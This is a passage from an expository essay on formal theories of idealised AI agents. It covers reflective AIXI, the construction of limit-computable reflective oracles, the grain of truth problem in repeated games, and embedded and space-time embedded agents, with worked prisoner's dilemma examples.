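The agent still might not use such knowledge when it plans. Reflective AIXI's environments take its actions as input, and its formula calculates value on the assumption that each later action will be the best one available. If wine changes the machine's answer before the machine records that answer, the record gives reflective AIXI no reason to stop assuming that it will answer well, so it drinks the wine.

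Reflective AIXI also represents death differently. AIXI can represent death as an end to percepts, but in reflective AIXI the oracle reassigns the missing probability to ordinary percepts. A reflective agent therefore needs a hypothesis in which an explicit death percept repeats forever. This hypothesis is computable, so it belongs to the class, but its weight again depends on the prior.

### Approximating the oracle

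The existence proof doesn't show how to find a reflective oracle. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) constructs one that is limit-computable. The procedure lists all possible queries and, at stage $k$, considers tables of answers to the first $k$. Each answer is a probability, rounded to a multiple of $2^{-k}$. At stage 3, each of the three queries has nine possible answers, which makes 729 tables.

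To test a table, the procedure runs the machines in the queries for $k$ steps, using the table as their oracle. If a machine hasn't finished by then, or makes a query that isn't in the table, the procedure stops it and counts its output as missing. Stopping a machine can only lower the probabilities of its outputs, so any violation of the rules found in these short runs is genuine. No reflective oracle is then close to the table, and the procedure can discard the table for good.

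A table that passes may fail later, when the machines have run for longer. The procedure therefore extends each surviving table to more queries and finer values, and backtracks when every extension fails. There are finitely many tables at each stage, and a reflective oracle exists, so some sequence of successive extensions never fails. The procedure's tables converge to a reflective oracle, but nobody can ever tell whether it will have to backtrack again.

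Wyeth and Hutter consider this a strong point in favour of reflective AIXI. It gives the agent an algorithm that we can stop at any time for a provisional answer, which is better than any result proved for exact AIXI. They suggest it might even lead to an effective approximation of AIXI. However, the provisional agent lacks the ideal agent's guarantees. If we always stop after a fixed number of stages, we get an ordinary computable agent, and some program can predict and contradict it.

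The existence of this limit-computable oracle also proves that reflective oracles can't in general solve the halting problem. If some machine could decide halting with any reflective oracle, it could do so with this one. A second machine could then use those halting answers to calculate the oracle's response to a question about itself, and deterministically do the opposite. The oracle would have no consistent answer to that question, so the first machine can't exist.

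### The grain of truth problem

Game theorists had been looking for a class that contains its own reasoners since 1993, when the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who learn about each other in a repeated game. Each player has a prior over the others' strategies and plays a best response to its current beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium if every player's prior gives some weight, called a "grain of truth", to the strategies the others use. It is hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about the class.

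A small hypothesis class can contain the agent. One example, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until a fixed round or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and defect from then on. A player who believes its opponent uses one of these strategies will cooperate until it expects a defection soon and then defect first, which is also a strategy in the class.

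Leike and colleagues point out that adding tit for tat, which begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, destroys this property. For example, the rewards could be those from the game between twins (3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 if only one defects), with each round counting half as much as the one before. Against tit for tat, constant cooperation and constant defection then each earn 6. Alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection, earns $5/(1-\tfrac14)\approx6.67$, the most any strategy can earn. No strategy in the enlarged class alternates against tit for tat, so a player who is confident that its opponent is playing tit for tat will use a strategy that the opponent thinks impossible.

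Leike and colleagues solve the problem by using the class of all strategies that a machine can carry out with one fixed reflective oracle. This class contains every computable strategy. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that a Bayesian agent over the corresponding class of environments has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other Bayesian agents of equal power.

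The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Cole Wyeth, Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor say that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. Their central step is to construct a mixture of strategies, $\zeta$, that dominates every strategy in the class and also belongs to the class.

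A simple weighted sum might not belong to the class, because its forecasts are ratios, which need not rise steadily towards their limits. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this with a program $Q$ that refers to itself. After history $h$, it outputs action $a_t$ with probability

$$Q(a_t\mid h)=\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\frac{\pi(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}{\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})}\,\pi(a_t\mid h),$$

where $w_\pi$ is the weight of strategy $\pi$ and $\zeta$ is the distribution that results when the oracle fills in the missing probability of $Q$. The program obtains its own text by Kleene's trick and passes it to the oracle, which lets it estimate the denominator to any precision without running itself. Only the numerator remains to be approximated from below, so the whole expression rises towards its limit.

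To see that $\zeta$ dominates, note that the oracle only adds probability, so $\zeta(a_t\mid h)$ is at least $Q(a_t\mid h)$. If we multiply both by $\zeta(a_{<t}\,\|\,e_{<t})$, the denominator cancels:

$$\zeta(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t})\;\ge\;\sum_\pi w_\pi\,\pi(a_{1:t}\,\|\,e_{<t}).$$

A player who uses $\zeta$ to predict an opponent therefore learns to predict any strategy in the class. Wyeth and colleagues combine this with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to show that if all players use $\zeta$ as their prior and respond optimally in a known, computable, repeated game, then with probability one their play eventually resembles a Nash equilibrium as closely as we like. The players don't need to know each other's rewards or assume that the others are rational.

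### How rational players come to randomise

Economists had published several proofs that something like this was impossible. John Nachbar showed that, in certain repeated games, no class of strategies can satisfy four conditions at once. Players must be able to learn to predict each other, a simple change to a strategy must produce another strategy in the class, and each player must have a nearly best response in the class. Every randomised strategy must also have a deterministic counterpart in the class that takes only actions to which the randomised strategy gives reasonable probability.

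The oracle class violates the last condition. It contains a strategy that, at step $t$, asks the oracle what the $t$-th machine on a list would do and does the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is somewhere on the list, so each will at some step choose an action that this strategy never takes at that step. The class needs randomness, because removing it would bring back the contradiction in matching pennies.

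Dean Foster and Peyton Young raised a different objection. A rational player is willing to randomise only if two actions have exactly equal value. If we add a tiny random real number to each reward, exact ties have probability zero, so rational players choose fixed actions. They then either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit their predictions.

Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable and doesn't allow arbitrary real perturbations. They add that the oracle fills in the missing probability of many machines in the mixture, so it can make the values of two actions exactly equal. This answer is mathematically valid, but it makes the result depend heavily on the oracle. The players randomise at the right rate because the oracle makes the two actions exactly equal in value under their beliefs.

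### Unknown games and one's own policy

Bayesian players may fail to reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn the rules of the game. A grain of truth doesn't help a player who wrongly believes that an unfamiliar action is disastrous and so never tries it. A player that uses Thompson sampling explores more, because it acts as if an environment drawn at random according to its credences were the true one.

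If every player uses Thompson sampling over all environments that a machine with the oracle can produce, then for any $\varepsilon>0$, the probability that each player is within $\varepsilon$ of a best response approaches one. This holds for any computable game, repeated or not, and players don't need to know that there are other players. With the limit-computable oracle, their strategies are also limit-computable.

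The theorem requires a prior whose weights sum to one and can be calculated by the agent to any precision, because a Thompson sampler must draw an environment from it. The weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ don't meet these conditions. "Best response" means the best from the player's current position, so two robots that have destroyed their factory can satisfy the theorem while receiving no reward.

Wyeth and colleagues also fill the gap in Self-AIXI. If policies and environments use the same reflective oracle, there are dominant mixtures $\zeta$ over policies and $\xi$ over environments, and some version of Self-AIXI's own policy belongs to the policy class. The agent can therefore consistently believe that it might be following the policy that its beliefs produce. The proof does not establish Catt and colleagues' condition on what happens after actions the agent doesn't take. So the agent can learn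 to predict its own actions, but there is still no proof that it will perform as well as reflective AIXI.

### Modelling oneself as part of the world

Self-AIXI models its policy and its environment separately. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, November 2025) calls agents "decoupled" if they treat their policies as separate from the world. Each hypothesis of an "embedded" agent is a universe that describes the agent and its surroundings together, so the agent's beliefs about itself can change its beliefs about the world, and vice versa.

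The difference already appears in the prior. Suppose a robot has a controller that takes 1,000 bits to describe, and its environment contains a second robot with the same controller. Self-AIXI multiplies the weight of a policy by the weight of an environment, so it counts the controller's description twice and gives the pair a weight of about $2^{-2000}$, ignoring the rest of the world. A program for the whole universe can store the controller once and run it twice. If the instruction to do so takes 10 bits, the weight is $2^{-1010}$, larger by a factor of $2^{990}$. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under a universal prior over universes, the agent's policy and its environment always share some mutual information, so learning about one gives information about the other.

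Embedded universal agents have such a prior over a class that includes all computable universes. Their construction builds on reflective oracles and on Self-AIXI's way of predicting its own actions. These agents satisfy the grain-of-truth property, so their predictions converge to the truth even when the universe contains other agents like them. This includes the full regress in which each agent predicts the others' predictions about it.

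Such agents may not play a Nash equilibrium in a game, because they treat their own choices as evidence about similar agents. The paper therefore introduces two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent acts optimally given its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents respond to their actual similarities. The main convergence theorem is that embedded Bayesian agents with a grain of truth come arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium.

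In the prisoner's dilemma with the same rewards as before, suppose an agent believes that the other agent will match its move with probability $m$, whichever move it makes. Cooperating is then worth $3m$ and defecting is worth $m+5(1-m)=5-4m$, so the agent cooperates if $m$ is above 5/7. Two agents that both have $m$ above 5/7 can cooperate forever.

Each agent believes the other would match a defection, but this belief may be false. If both always cooperate, neither finds out. Their predictions of what actually happens are perfect, but their cooperation depends on a belief about something that doesn't happen. The belief is correct for exact copies but may be wrong for agents that have only behaved alike so far. The convergence theorem covers only subjective equilibria, which allow such errors.

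### The agent as bits on a tape

All of these agents still have a policy that nothing in the world can change. Orseau and Ring drop this assumption in stages in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. Wyeth and Hutter describe the most extreme version, in which the agent is only bits on the tape of the machine that computes the environment. Those bits might hold a learning program, but the environment's rules can overwrite them like any others.

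| Agent | What its hypotheses describe | Does its class contain the agent? | Limit on computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | Environments | No | None |
| Reflective AIXI | Environments | Yes, as another agent in the world | None |
| Self-AIXI with a reflective oracle | Environments and, separately, policies | Yes, as one of the policies | None |
| Embedded universal agent | Universes that include the agent | Yes, as part of a universe | None |
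| Space-time embedded agent | Whatever its bits encode | Depends on the bits | Set by the environment |

This model covers every accident and rewrite that critics of AIXI have described. The anvil overwrites the agent's bits with garbage, and the power surge flips a few of them. Wyeth and Hutter accept that the model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. AIXI's definition specifies how to weigh hypotheses and choose actions, and the regret bound and the convergence theorem follow from it. A model in which the agent can be any string of bits doesn't specify how the agent learns, or whether it learns at all.

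The objection is fair if we want instructions for building an agent. The model is still useful for scoring agents, because it accounts for the computation that thinking requires and the risk of being overwritten, both of which the oracle constructions leave out.

### What depends on the choice of oracle

Reflective AIXI is a family of agents, one for each reflective oracle, and nobody has found a reason to prefer a particular one. The obliging machine shows how easily oracles can differ, and the differences can be much larger. If a machine never outputs anything, an oracle may assign its missing probability in any way, so the machine could be treated as printing any sequence, including a list of which programs halt. Wyeth and colleagues prove that every probability distribution over sequences is computable with some reflective oracle, though no single oracle works for all of them.

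The choice of oracle is arbitrary in a deeper way than the choice of universal machine, because changing the oracle can remove a hypothesis from the class, and then no constant bounds the loss. A different universal machine changes a hypothesis's weight by at most a constant factor, so the hypothesis stays in the class.

The results about several agents also assume that all of them use the same oracle. In the driving example, suppose Ann's oracle has everyone keep left and Bob's has everyone keep right. Each knows the other's code but confidently predicts the wrong side, so they crash. They might learn from this, since always keeping right is a computable strategy. But if Bob's oracle makes him behave in a more complicated way, his strategy may not be in Ann's class.

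Wyeth and colleagues call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. They suggest the assumption may be reasonable for members of a common culture or for the parts of a single mind. The assumption is easiest to defend for a single agent that predicts itself, because the agent can use the same oracle for its self-model and its model of the world. The true environment doesn't need to contain an oracle, as long as some machine in the class describes that environment.

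The real world contains no reflective oracles, as Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor note. They expect that real systems that predict each other will need to be uncertain about mathematical facts, such as the result of a long calculation. Reflective AIXI has no such uncertainty, because the oracle gives it the probabilities for every machine at once.

For the same reason, the theory is of little help to a machine deciding whether to upgrade itself. An approximation might have run the search for an oracle through 1,000 stages and be able to buy hardware to run 2,000. The extra stages might reveal that its present table of answers is wrong, but it can't find out without running them. The theorems describe the limit, where the extra stages make no difference. Wyeth and Hutter call unbounded computation the main limitation of reflective AIXI, and they leave open how the agent would treat repeated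 self-improvement.
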